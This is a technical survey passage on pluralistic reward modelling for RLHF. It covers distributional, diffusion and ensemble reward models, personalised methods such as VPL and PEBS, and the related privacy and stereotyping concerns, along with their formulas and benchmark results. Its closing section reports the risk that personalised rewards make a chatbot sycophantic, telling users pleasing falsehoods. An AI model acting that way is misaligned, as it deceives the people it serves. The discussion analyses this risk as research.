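In the two Olmo families, supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity more than preference training did. This result doesn't show how much amplification occurs in commercial chatbots, whose developers may use human votes, learned reward models and different values of β. A direct test would train copies of one starting model on the same contested votes at several values of β, then count how often each copy chooses the river or the weaver. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the formula describes real training well, the more popular answer's share should rise from about 60% towards 98% as β falls from 1 to 0.1.

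## Reward models that predict a distribution of scores

Suppose half of readers would rate the river metaphor 5 out of 5 and half would rate it 1, while all of them would rate a plainer line 3. A reward model trained to predict the average rating gives both a 3. A distributional reward model predicts the probability of each score, so it can predict a wide spread for the metaphor and a narrow one for the plainer line.

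The spread of a predicted score distribution can represent disagreement or the model's own uncertainty. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend theirs to show how scores vary between raters or labelling criteria, which more data would not remove. The reward model for generated images in *Z-Reward* (2026) also predicts a probability for each score level, but the paper treats the spread as the model's uncertainty rather than the spread of annotators' ratings.

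### Learning a spread from comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues call their approach distributional preference learning and tested two versions of it. The mean-and-variance model has two outputs for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which define a bell curve of possible scores. To predict a comparison, the model treats each response's score as an independent random draw from its curve. The chance that A's draw is higher is

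P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If both standard deviations are 1, a lead of 0.36 gives the river a 60% chance of beating the weaver.

The categorical model outputs a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. Its predicted chance that A wins is the probability that A's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. For example, with only two possible scores, the river might have a 60% chance of the high one and the weaver a 40% chance. The probability that the river scores high and the weaver scores low is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the probability of a tie is 0.48, so the river's predicted chance of winning is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60.

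To measure how much hidden context matters in a dataset, the researchers adapted a statistic from regression:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

An r² near 1 means that the text explains nearly all the variation in scores. The tests used HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset with mixed labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The mean-and-variance model's r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical model's values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

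Both models therefore detected the mixture without any information about it, but their estimates of the effect's size differ. On the helpfulness labels, hidden context accounts for 11% of the variation under the mean-and-variance model and 37% under the categorical model. The r² values are useful for comparing datasets with the same kind of model, but not for estimating how much raters disagree.

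### Using graded preferences and ratings

Zhang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on labels that record whether each annotator's preference was slight or significant. The model predicts a bell curve for the difference between two scores. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. The area under each part of the curve is the predicted share of annotators who would give that label. The loss is the KL divergence between the predicted shares and the annotators' labels.

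They also dropped the assumption that the two scores vary independently, since a rater will probably score similar responses alike. During training, the variance of the difference is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where the correlation ρ is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. To find contested pairs, they subtracted a multiple of σ_A + σ_B from the gap between the means. A low result means that the spreads are wide relative to the gap.

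Their five-way classifier, which they also used to find divisive WildBench prompts, predicts the probability of each rating for a single response, so they trained it only on HelpSteer2. Its loss is again a KL divergence, and the response with the higher expected rating wins. Its measure of divisiveness is the probability of a 1 times the probability of a 5. For the river in the opening example, that would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible value.

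The table compares these models on the same 500 held-out pairs per dataset that the researchers used to test ordinary reward models. The AUROC columns show how well each model identifies substantially diverging pairs.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean-variance, loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
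| Mean-variance, graded preferences | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Training on graded preferences improved detection without reducing accuracy. The researchers changed the labels, the loss and the correlation at the same time, so the table doesn't show which change helped most.

Even the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.648, is weak. About 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs are substantially diverging. If a developer flagged the 15% of pairs with the highest divisiveness values, only about 27% of the flagged pairs would be substantially diverging, compared with 15% if the pairs were flagged at random. This estimate assumes that the classifier's values for substantially diverging pairs and for all other pairs follow bell curves of equal width.

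A developer can also make better use of a single score. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had a language model judge each training pair ten times and calculated a margin m, which is 1 if all ten judgements agree and 0 if they split evenly. Their loss is

loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m)

where σ is the logistic function again. The margin pushes the scores further apart on pairs where the judgements agree. For the test, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. On 106 prompts with several good answers, the average error in the predicted vote share fell from 26 to 23 percentage points, and the correlation with the estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. These are modest gains on a small test, and the "votes" are one model's repeated samples and the annotators' guesses about other people.

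### Why a bell curve cannot show two camps

A bell curve has only one peak. The river's ratings of 1 and 5 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation peaks at 3, a rating nobody gave. It puts 38% of the probability between 2 and 4, where there are no ratings, and 32% below 1 or above 5, which is off the scale.

This can lead to wrong predictions about votes. If everyone rates another metaphor 4, half of readers still prefer the river, but the bell curve gives the river only a 31% chance of winning. It can't put half its probability at 5 without also putting a lot in the middle.

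The categorical model and the five-way classifier can represent two peaks, but only on a fixed set of scores. Wang and colleagues use a diffusion reward model, which can represent two peaks without a fixed set of scores. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to turn random noise into something that resembles their training data, and this one generates scores.

### Generating scores by diffusion

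The model starts from an existing reward model, FsfairX, without its scoring layer. This network has 7.5 billion parameters, which stay fixed, and it converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A much smaller network of about 12 million parameters then generates the scores. In training, the researchers take a rating r₀ from the dataset and mix it with random noise ε:

r_t = √a_t · r₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

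The number a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases, so noise gradually replaces the rating. The small network receives r_t, t and the description of the response, and is trained to predict ε with a squared-error loss. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times from different noise produces 32 possible scores, which together approximate a distribution. The main version generates 19 scores at once, for attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. Many of its training ratings, including those in UltraFeedback, its largest source, come from AI models rather than people.

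Datasets that contain only comparisons have no ratings to add noise to. For these, Wang and colleagues assign made-up scores of 0.5 to the winning response and −0.5 to the losing one, and add a Bradley-Terry loss. If rivers win 60% of their comparisons, their training targets will be 0.5 in 60% of cases and −0.5 in the rest. Two peaks in this version's output could therefore simply mean that similar responses sometimes win and sometimes lose.

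The main version averages 66.2 across six benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM, a scalar reward model with the same training data and underlying network. More than half of that lead comes from one benchmark, RMB, and the average lead on the other five is about two points. FsfairX with its original scoring layer gets 64.3. URM, which predicts a bell curve, gets 66.1, so there is little evidence here that a more flexible shape improves accuracy. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model of similar size, gets 76.9, but its developers trained it on far more data.

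Benchmarks with one designated answer are a poor test of a predicted distribution, so Wang and colleagues also compared the generated helpfulness scores with the repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. They measured the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability would have to move along the rating scale to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 0.804 for the diffusion model and 1.030 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution of ratings for every response.

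Most of these responses have only three ratings, so no model could reduce the distance to zero. If 50% of the population gave the middle score, 20% gave each score next to it and 5% gave each extreme, a perfect prediction would still be 0.59 away from three random ratings on average. By that standard, the diffusion model closes about half of the gap between the baseline and a perfect prediction. For correctness, the diffusion model had a lower Wasserstein distance than the baseline but did slightly worse on two other measures of distance.

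### What the false alarms imply

The diffusion model predicts several peaks for 63.2% of responses with both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 37.6% of responses whose ratings are at most one point apart. The rate is 55.5% for all responses whose ratings differ by two points or more. The table combines these rates with how common each kind of response is.

| Human ratings | Share of all responses | Share of responses with several predicted peaks |
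|---|---|---|
| At most one point apart | 57% | 47% |
| Two or more points apart, but not both low and high | 19% | 19% |
| Both low and high | 24% | 34% |

When the model predicts a distribution of scores with several peaks, the human ratings are more likely to be close together than to include both low and high ones. A developer could use the prediction to choose which responses get extra human ratings, but it doesn't prove that people are divided.

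Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. If a population is split evenly between two camps, three randomly chosen raters will all come from the same camp 25% of the time, so their ratings will agree. Collecting 25 ratings of each response, as Jiang and colleagues did for Infinity-Chat, would show how often this happens.

The sampling settings are another reason for caution, because the settings that rank responses best may not represent human ratings most faithfully. By default, Wang and colleagues strengthen the text's influence on each denoising step by a factor of 7. A factor of 1 would sample from the distribution the network learned, but it lowers the score on the RewardBench v2 benchmark from 65.6 to 57.6. Using 50 denoising steps instead of 10 lowers the score to 51.3, although more steps should normally follow the learned distribution more closely.

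### Why comparisons do not determine the variance

Mean-and-variance models have a further problem that no number of comparisons can fix. The predicted vote depends only on the gap in means divided by the combined standard deviation, so votes can't determine either quantity separately. If the gap is 1 and the total variance is 1, the ratio is 1 and the prediction is Φ(1), or 84%. If the gap is 2 and the total variance is 4, the combined standard deviation is 2, so the prediction is still 84%.

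Graded preferences help because their cut-offs set a scale. With the cut-offs that Zhang and colleagues use, the two descriptions predict different labels.

| Gap in means | Total variance | A's score is higher | A significantly preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 84% | 31% | 24% |
| 2 | 4 | 84% | 60% | 12% |

Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all predicted votes unchanged. Using one number for all prompts is fairly harmless because it also preserves the order of the responses, whether a developer ranks them by mean, variance or any quantile. But raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have a different number without changing the predicted votes. A wider spread on one prompt than on another may therefore not mean that people are more divided about it.

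Their remedy is to add coarse quality labels for individual responses. Each label records whether the response is poor, middling or good, as defined by two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that a response's score exceeds each threshold, and z₁ and z₂ are the points on a standard bell curve with those probabilities below them, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

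For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response has an 84% chance of exceeding −1 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean must be 1 and the standard deviation 2. The training loss is the usual loss on the votes plus a weighted loss for predicting the quality labels.

In simulations where the quality labels and the votes came from the same distribution of scores, this method recovered the means and standard deviations. For the real datasets, Fang and colleagues took the labels from an external reward model or an LLM judge. The table gives results for 3-billion-parameter models using labels from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

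| Training data | Model | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Mean-variance | 73.2% | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| MultiPref | Mean-variance with quality labels | 80.4% | 58.2% | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean-variance | 78.7% | 60.3% | 0.264 |
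| HelpSteer3 | Mean-variance with quality labels | 83.8% | 61.4% | 0.246 |

The quality labels clearly improve accuracy on RewardBench, but their effect on how well the models predict the human preferences in PPE-P is smaller and less consistent. With MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model still predicts those preferences best.

Identifying the variance may explain little of these gains, because the labels contain knowledge from other models, some of them much better than the models being trained. The external reward model alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench. A fair test would train a Bradley-Terry model on the same labels, but Fang and colleagues don't report one.

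The source of the labels also affects what the variance means. The proof assumes that quality labels and votes reflect the same variation in people's opinions. In the experiments, one model gives each response one label, so the labels don't show whether people disagree. The researchers also discarded every pair with a tied vote, which removed some of the most contested comparisons. Ratings of each response by several people would be a better source of labels.

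### Scoring responses cautiously

Developers can use a predicted distribution of scores to penalise responses that some people may strongly dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this by ranking responses on the 1st percentile of the distribution, the score that 99% of draws should exceed. They tested the method on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, each with one safe answer and one harmful one. All the models below learned from the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

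| Model | Ranked by | Harmful answer ranked higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In one pair, one answer was a refusal and the other was a harmful answer that listed tools for cutting down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful answer a higher mean than the refusal, but also a higher variance because the answer was both helpful and harmful. Its low quantile was therefore below the refusal's.

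Each rate in the table has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the mean-and-variance model's advantage over the single-score model is uncertain. The categorical model's larger advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. But the categorical model still ranked the harmful answer higher more often than the model trained only on harmlessness, which did so 3.7% of the time.

Other researchers found smaller benefits when they applied the idea to ordinary requests. Wang and colleagues ranked responses by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, which improved benchmark scores by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Fang and colleagues selected the best of up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts and found that lower quantiles led to better choices. But they measured quality with another reward model, so the result doesn't show whether people with minority tastes liked the choices.

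### The cost to responses that some people love

A penalty on spread is reasonable if a low score means that a response is dangerous. For matters of taste, it favours bland responses. Suppose half of readers rate a daring metaphor 5 and half rate it 2, while everyone rates a bland one 3. The daring metaphor has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With a penalty of 0.4 standard deviations, it scores 3.5 − 0.6 = 2.9, which is below the bland one's 3.

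Some people might accept that result, because half of readers like the bland metaphor more. The penalty can also reject a response that every reader likes at least as much as the bland metaphor. If 90% of readers rate a metaphor 3 and 10% rate it 5, its mean is 3.2 and its standard deviation is 0.6. It scores 2.96, below the bland metaphor's 3, because unusually high ratings raise the standard deviation as well as unusually low ones.

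A low quantile of the actual ratings avoids this mistake, since the lowest rating for both metaphors is 3, but a low quantile of a fitted bell curve still makes it, because that quantile is the mean minus a fixed number of standard deviations (2.33 for the 1% quantile). Even an exact quantile can let a small group of readers determine a response's score. If 2% of readers rate a response 1 and the other 98% rate it 5, its 1% quantile is 1, so it loses to any response that everyone rates 2.

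Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could remove contested pairs from RLHF or treat them differently. With current detectors, this would mostly affect pairs that people do not strongly disagree about. Developers would also still have to decide what the chatbot should do instead. For instance, giving two contested answers equal rewards would only preserve any bias the starting model had toward one of them.

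Wang and colleagues also tried leaving out the 30% of comparisons their model was least certain about. On the helpfulness pairs in RMB, accuracy rose from 80.8% on the full set to 88.1% on the remaining comparisons. The model's uncertainty could therefore help developers decide which pairs to send to human raters. But developers can also use an ordinary reward model and leave out the pairs with the smallest score gaps, and the researchers don't report how well that would have worked.

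### Averaging restores a single score

RLHF algorithms need one reward for each response. When Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot with their diffusion model, they averaged the 32 samples and then the 19 attributes. The resulting chatbot scored 74.8 on the MT-Bench benchmark, compared with 73.6 with rewards from FsfairX and 71.5 with rewards from ArmoRM. The improvement can't come from the shape of the distribution, because averaging removed it before training.

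Averaging the predicted scores also causes training to amplify small leads again. Suppose 60% of raters give the river a 5 and the weaver a 1, and 40% do the opposite. A perfect distributional model would predict two peaks for each metaphor, with a mean of 3.4 for the river and 2.6 for the weaver. If β is 0.1 and the starting model produces both equally often, that gap of 0.8 makes the best policy choose the river 99.97% of the time.

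Rewarding each response with a randomly drawn score would not help, because the objective averages over the draws, so the best policy stays the same. Quantiles and variance penalties can change which response gets the higher reward, but they still produce one number for each response. To keep both metaphors in use, a developer would also have to change the objective, for example by adding the entropy term that Xiao and colleagues propose.

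### Who gave the high scores

A separate distribution for each response also leaves out which raters gave which scores. Suppose half of readers like river metaphors and half don't, and a writer improves the rhythm of a river metaphor. The readers who like them raise their rating from 4 to 5, and the others raise theirs from 1 to 2. Everyone prefers the new version. But a model that predicts both distributions perfectly and draws from them independently gives the new version only a 75% chance of winning, because a quarter of the time it compares a 2 for the new version with a 4 for the old one.

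The correlation that Zhang and colleagues add during training would not correct this example, because they estimate it from the share of ties and no reader here calls a tie. To predict the unanimous vote, a model needs to represent that the same people gave both high ratings.

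## Separate reward models for groups and individuals

A developer can use two reward functions to represent the readers who split over river metaphors, one for each half. Both functions score the version with the better rhythm above the original, so together they predict the unanimous vote that separate score distributions fail to predict.

### Matching the votes with several functions

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) train an ensemble of reward functions without knowing who cast which vote. Each function has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The predicted vote share of response A over response B is the total weight of the functions that score A higher. The calibration error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual vote shares, and it is zero when the ensemble is pairwise calibrated.

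Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble of 1/(4ε) reward functions, rounded up, can reach any target error ε. Suppose we choose k raters at random and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/k. The share of chosen raters who prefer A then varies around the true share p with variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average error over all such random choices is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one choice must do that well. Taking the square root, the typical error is at most 10 percentage points with 25 functions and at most 5 with 100, however many raters, prompts or responses there are.

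Matching every vote share exactly is harder. For ten possible responses to one prompt, 46 functions are always enough. But even deciding whether a table of vote shares could come from people with consistent rankings is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for long lists of responses.

Developers don't have each rater's reward function to draw from, so Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one function at a time:

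1. Train a reward model to match the vote shares, using a squared-error loss.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's predicted share from the actual share to get the residual.
3. Train another reward model to match the residuals, add it to the ensemble, and recalculate all the weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error on separate data stops falling.

Suppose the first function prefers the river to the weaver. On its own, it predicts that the river will get 100% of the vote. The actual share is 60%, so the residual is −40 points. The next function can't output a probability below zero, so training pushes it as far as possible towards the weaver. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the two functions together predict the vote exactly.

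The researchers trained ensembles of up to eight functions on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of comparisons between Reddit post summaries, and PersonalLLM, where the votes came from ten reward models. They compared each ensemble with the best possible single function that picks one winner for every pair. On all four datasets, two to four functions were enough to beat that single function on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six.

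That is a low standard on most of these datasets. If the minority has a share q of the vote, naming the winner gives a squared error of q², while predicting 50% gives (0.5 − q)². Predicting 50% for every pair is better on average if the minority's average share is above 25%, and an ensemble can do this by combining one function with its exact reverse. The minority averaged 37% in MultiPref, 26% in HelpSteer2, 24% in PersonalLLM and 16% in the Reddit data, so only the Reddit result is clear evidence that the ensemble learned something about how people vote. An ordinary reward model fitted to the vote shares would be a better comparison.

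Another use of an ensemble is to train a separate chatbot on each reward function. Each chatbot can then give its own top answer almost every time without removing the minority's answer from the collection. Halpern and colleagues note that their definition fits the chatbots' behaviour best when the KL penalty is weak. A single shared chatbot would still need a rule for combining the functions, including any protection for small groups.

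Assigning users to these chatbots at random would reproduce the 60–40 split, but if people have lasting tastes, users would get their preferred metaphor only 52% of the time. The 60% who prefer the river would get it 60% of the time, and the 40% who prefer the weaver would get it 40% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). Giving everyone the river would satisfy 60%. To do better, the developer has to learn something about each user or let users choose a chatbot.

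### Two tastes that may or may not go together

Matching every vote share doesn't show which tastes belong to the same people. Suppose a population splits evenly between the river and the weaver, and also between short and long answers to the question about gold and silver gifts. The vote shares would be the same whether the two tastes were linked or unrelated.

| Preferences | Linked tastes | Unrelated tastes |
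|---|---|---|
| River and short answers | 50% | 25% |
| River and long answers | 0% | 25% |
| Weaver and short answers | 0% | 25% |
| Weaver and long answers | 50% | 25% |

Both populations vote 50–50 on each question. An ensemble with one function for "river and short" and another for "weaver and long" is perfectly calibrated for either population. But if the tastes are unrelated, half of users have a combination of tastes that neither function represents. An ensemble of "river and long" and "weaver and short" also matches the 50–50 votes, even in the linked population, where nobody has those combinations.

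A developer can't tell the two populations apart from anonymous single votes, however many there are, but can do so if a few people answer both questions. If tastes are unrelated, the chance that ten random people each have one of the two linked combinations is 1 in 1,024. Real answers are noisier, so the developer would need more people, but would have to record only that two answers came from the same person.

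Halpern and colleagues limit the total weight of outliers, meaning functions that disagree with raters unusually often. That doesn't help here, because all four possible functions disagree with a random vote exactly half the time. The limit is also weak on real contested data. To count as an outlier, a function must disagree with random votes at least twice as often as the best function, plus a margin that grows with the calibration error. In MultiPref, even the best function disagrees with at least 37% of votes, so at a calibration error of 0.01, an outlier would have to disagree with over 100% of them.

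In practice, the network infers the missing links by generalising from the text. A function that favours short answers about gifts will probably favour short answers about travel too. That is a reasonable guess for length, but the vote shares can't confirm it.

### Inferring a user from a few choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces variational preference learning (VPL), a method that keeps each person's comparisons together. It doesn't need names, demographics or predefined groups.

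A network called the encoder reads a few of one user's past choices, typically two to eight, and estimates a list of numbers, z, that describes the user's tastes. It outputs a bell curve for each number, which is wide when the choices provide little evidence. The reward model then scores a response using both the text and z:

P(this user prefers A to B) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

Training maximizes the probability of the user's choices, minus a penalty for moving z's distribution away from a standard normal distribution. The encoder estimates z for a new user from their answers to a few questions, and the scores adapt without retraining.

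Differences in the scale of the scores cause a problem when developers train one chatbot to serve many values of z. Comparisons don't fix a common scale, so the reward model may learn a gap of 50 points between two responses for one user and 1 point for another whose preference is just as strong. Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to others in the data. This average always lies between 0 and 1 and is a Borda count for a single user.

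Early tests used simulated users, each of whom always preferred the response that scored highest on one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. Poddar and colleagues removed pairs on which all the user types agreed. With two equally common types, a single score can then match users' preferences only about half the time, so the advantage they found for VPL comes partly from how they built the test.

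Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that VPL can stop using z altogether. The reward model can predict many choices from the text alone, and the penalty discourages it from relying on z. To detect this, they reversed all of a user's choices. A working encoder should describe this imaginary user as the opposite of the real one, but a failed encoder gives both the same description. To prevent the failure, they train the encoder to flip the sign of its estimate when the choices are reversed. The table gives accuracy at predicting simulated users' choices.

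| Study | Language model | Types of user | Single score | VPL | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues | GPT-2 | 2 | 49.8% | 74.8% | – |
| Poddar and colleagues | GPT-2 | 4 | 53.5% | 61.5% | – |
| Kim and Kim | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Kim and Kim | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The single-score results for two types differ by 13 points between the studies, presumably because the researchers prepared the pairs differently. Kim and Kim found that with four types, VPL did not use z at any penalty strength they tried. With two types, z varied between users in the run shown here, but VPL was no more accurate than a single score, so variation in z doesn't guarantee better accuracy. The swap-guided method fixed the failure with four types but gained only about one point with two.

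Other successors keep the same basic design. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers each user's reward function from a reference set of that user's comparisons while allowing for uncertainty.

### Tests on real users

Simulated users are unusually consistent, so tests with real people matter more. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 723 participants in PRISM and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They kept only users who had made at least five comparisons, and only pairs on which LLM judges disagreed.

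Their own method, SynthesizeMe, writes a description of each user. A language model generates possible reasons for some of the user's choices, and the researchers keep the explanations that best help it predict the user's other choices. The model then summarises these explanations as a persona, which goes into the judge's prompt along with examples of the user's past choices. They also tested two other personalised methods. PAL describes each user as a mixture of a few prototype tastes, and GPO learns to predict new preferences directly from earlier ones.

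| Method, using Llama-3.1-8B | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| GPO | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| Reward model without personalisation | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.7% | 62.7% |

The ordinary reward model beat every existing personal one by at least six points. It had the advantage of learning from all the comparisons, including those by users with too little history for the personal methods, but a developer with the same data would have that advantage too. SynthesizeMe improved the LLM judge, while its effects on the reward model were within the margin of error.

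The best model tested in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scored 75.9%. In the main test, the general-purpose models received no information about the user, so this score doesn't measure how well the model adapts to people. For each question, a language model wrote one response that met the user's criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators rated the first kind higher for general helpfulness, at about 4.9 out of 5 compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the second, so a model could beat chance without knowing anything about the user.

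VPL did better on this benchmark. It scored 67.3% on lifestyle questions, compared with 57.5% for a Bradley-Terry model that Ma and colleagues trained from the same language model. On arts questions it scored one point lower than the Bradley-Terry model. An unpersonalised Skywork model of the same size matched VPL on lifestyle questions, at 67.0%, and beat it on arts questions. Personalised methods can therefore add information, but on current benchmarks better general training often helps as much.

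### Differences in how people use the scale

One rater may give the river metaphor 90 out of 100 and the weaver metaphor 70, while a stricter rater gives them 40 and 30. These raters use the scale differently, but both prefer the river, so a chatbot should give both raters the same metaphor. A rater who gives the river 30 and the weaver 40 has different taste.

*PEBS* corrects for scale use without retraining the reward model. It fits a straight line for each rater:

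predicted rating = slope × reward score + offset

The offset captures how generous a rater is, and the slope captures how far apart the rater places good and bad responses. A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so the method moves, or shrinks, each rater's slope towards the population average:

final slope = ω × own slope + (1 − ω) × average slope, with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true slopes across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose the average slope is 10, a rater's own estimate is 20, τ² is 9 and V is 27. Then ω is 0.25 and the final slope is 12.5. With four times as many ratings, V falls to 6.75 and the final slope rises to 15.7. The offset is calculated in the same way.

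Fitting a separate line for each rater, with shrinkage, reduced the typical error in predicted ratings for 1,394 PRISM raters by 8.58%, from 25.52 points with one line for everybody to 23.33. Without shrinkage, the error was 23.73. Most of the improvement comes from adjusting for how generously each rater scores, which reduces error by 7.46% on its own. The method also reduced error by 9.66% on PluriHarms. However, it is not reliable with every reward model. On HelpSteer2's coherence ratings, it made predictions much worse with two of the four base models.

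Accuracy at predicting which response a rater preferred stayed at 68.34% after the correction, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two scores. *PEBS* can therefore make ratings from different people easier to compare, but it can't be used to predict who would rather have the weaver. A low offset may also reflect real dissatisfaction with most chatbot answers rather than just habit, and a developer who subtracts it before pooling ratings would lose that information.

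### Little data and new users

Personalized methods need data from each person, and most people provide little. In Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, the median user had seven comparisons in the Chatbot Arena data and 22 in the PRISM data. On Chatbot Arena, each additional comparison between two and 15 raised the accuracy of the judge with SynthesizeMe by about 0.8 points. Kim and Kim acknowledge that supplying comparisons may burden users.

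Poddar and colleagues reduce the number of questions each user has to answer by selecting those whose answers should reveal most about z. In simulated control tasks, this achieved the same performance with half as many questions, though they did not test it on chatbot users. Shrinkage also reduces the number of ratings needed. The shrunken lines in *PEBS* beat the shared line once a rater has provided five ratings, while separate lines without shrinkage need about 20 to match it. With only three ratings, even the shrunken lines are worse than the shared line, so the shared line is better for new users at first.

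Developers could infer tastes from ordinary conversations instead of asking for comparisons. Zhang, Liu and August tested this on real users' conversations in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026). Language models often drew broad conclusions from little evidence, for example inferring from one translation request that someone was learning French. People judged personalised responses no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, although LLM judges widely rated the personalised ones as better. Reward models trained on the human ratings agreed with them only modestly.

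Checking the inferences first can remove many of these mistakes. In a small test with 250 inferred facts, a classifier flagged doubtful ones and a language model revised them, which raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%. The annotators were judging other people's conversations, so the users might have judged differently. Correct facts also don't guarantee a better response, because the chatbot still has to pick out the ones that are relevant to a request. The language models marked 20% to 40% more facts as relevant than people did.

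### Stereotypes and unusual tastes

A developer with little data about a user could predict the user's preferences from their age, gender or country. This amounts to stereotyping if people within a group disagree. If 60% of a group prefers short answers, giving short answers to the whole group fails the other 40%.

The evidence mostly favours using people's past choices instead of their demographics. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, Ryan and colleagues predicted PRISM users' preferences better from past choices (57.8%) than from demographics (53.9%). With a 3-billion-parameter judge, however, demographics did better (55.0% compared with 52.2%). In *PEBS*, gender was the only one of six characteristics clearly related to raters' offsets, and it explained just 1.8% of the variation. These offsets reflect how raters use the scale, so the result doesn't rule out larger group differences in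 taste. Demographics did help predict safety judgements in Parappan and Henao's study.

Methods that ignore demographics can still treat an unusual person as typical. VPL's penalty and PEBS's shrinkage pull users with little data towards the average. PEBS improved predictions for 71.9% of PRISM raters but worsened them for 28.1%. The PEBS paper recommends a separate check on minority raters when unusual views matter.

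Another safeguard is to let users read and correct what the system has inferred about them. SynthesizeMe's personas make this possible, whereas z is only a list of numbers. But the personas aren't very accurate. With the largest model, an LLM judge rated 56.1% of them a strong match for what the user had asked for in a survey, compared with 46% to 47% of personas paired with a random user.

### Privacy

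A person's past choices can reveal their politics, religion or health, even if the developer never asks about them. An ensemble trained on vote shares avoids this risk because it needs no record of who voted, but it can't learn which preferences tend to occur in the same person. A developer could keep that information by labelling each person's comparisons with a random code instead of a name, though a long record of choices might still identify someone.

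*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts VPL to federated learning, in which comparisons can stay on each user's device while the devices share updates to a common model. Each device estimates its own z. The developer has to collect less raw data, but privacy risks remain because z describes the user's tastes and model updates can leak information.

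### Telling people what they want to hear

If a user tends to choose answers that praise their ideas, an accurate personal reward model will score praise highly. Training a chatbot on those scores would make it more sycophantic, telling the user what they want to hear even when it is false. Ryan and colleagues warn of this risk and recommend that developers show users how a system has personalised its answers and enforce fixed ethical rules alongside the personalisation. They did not test whether these measures work.

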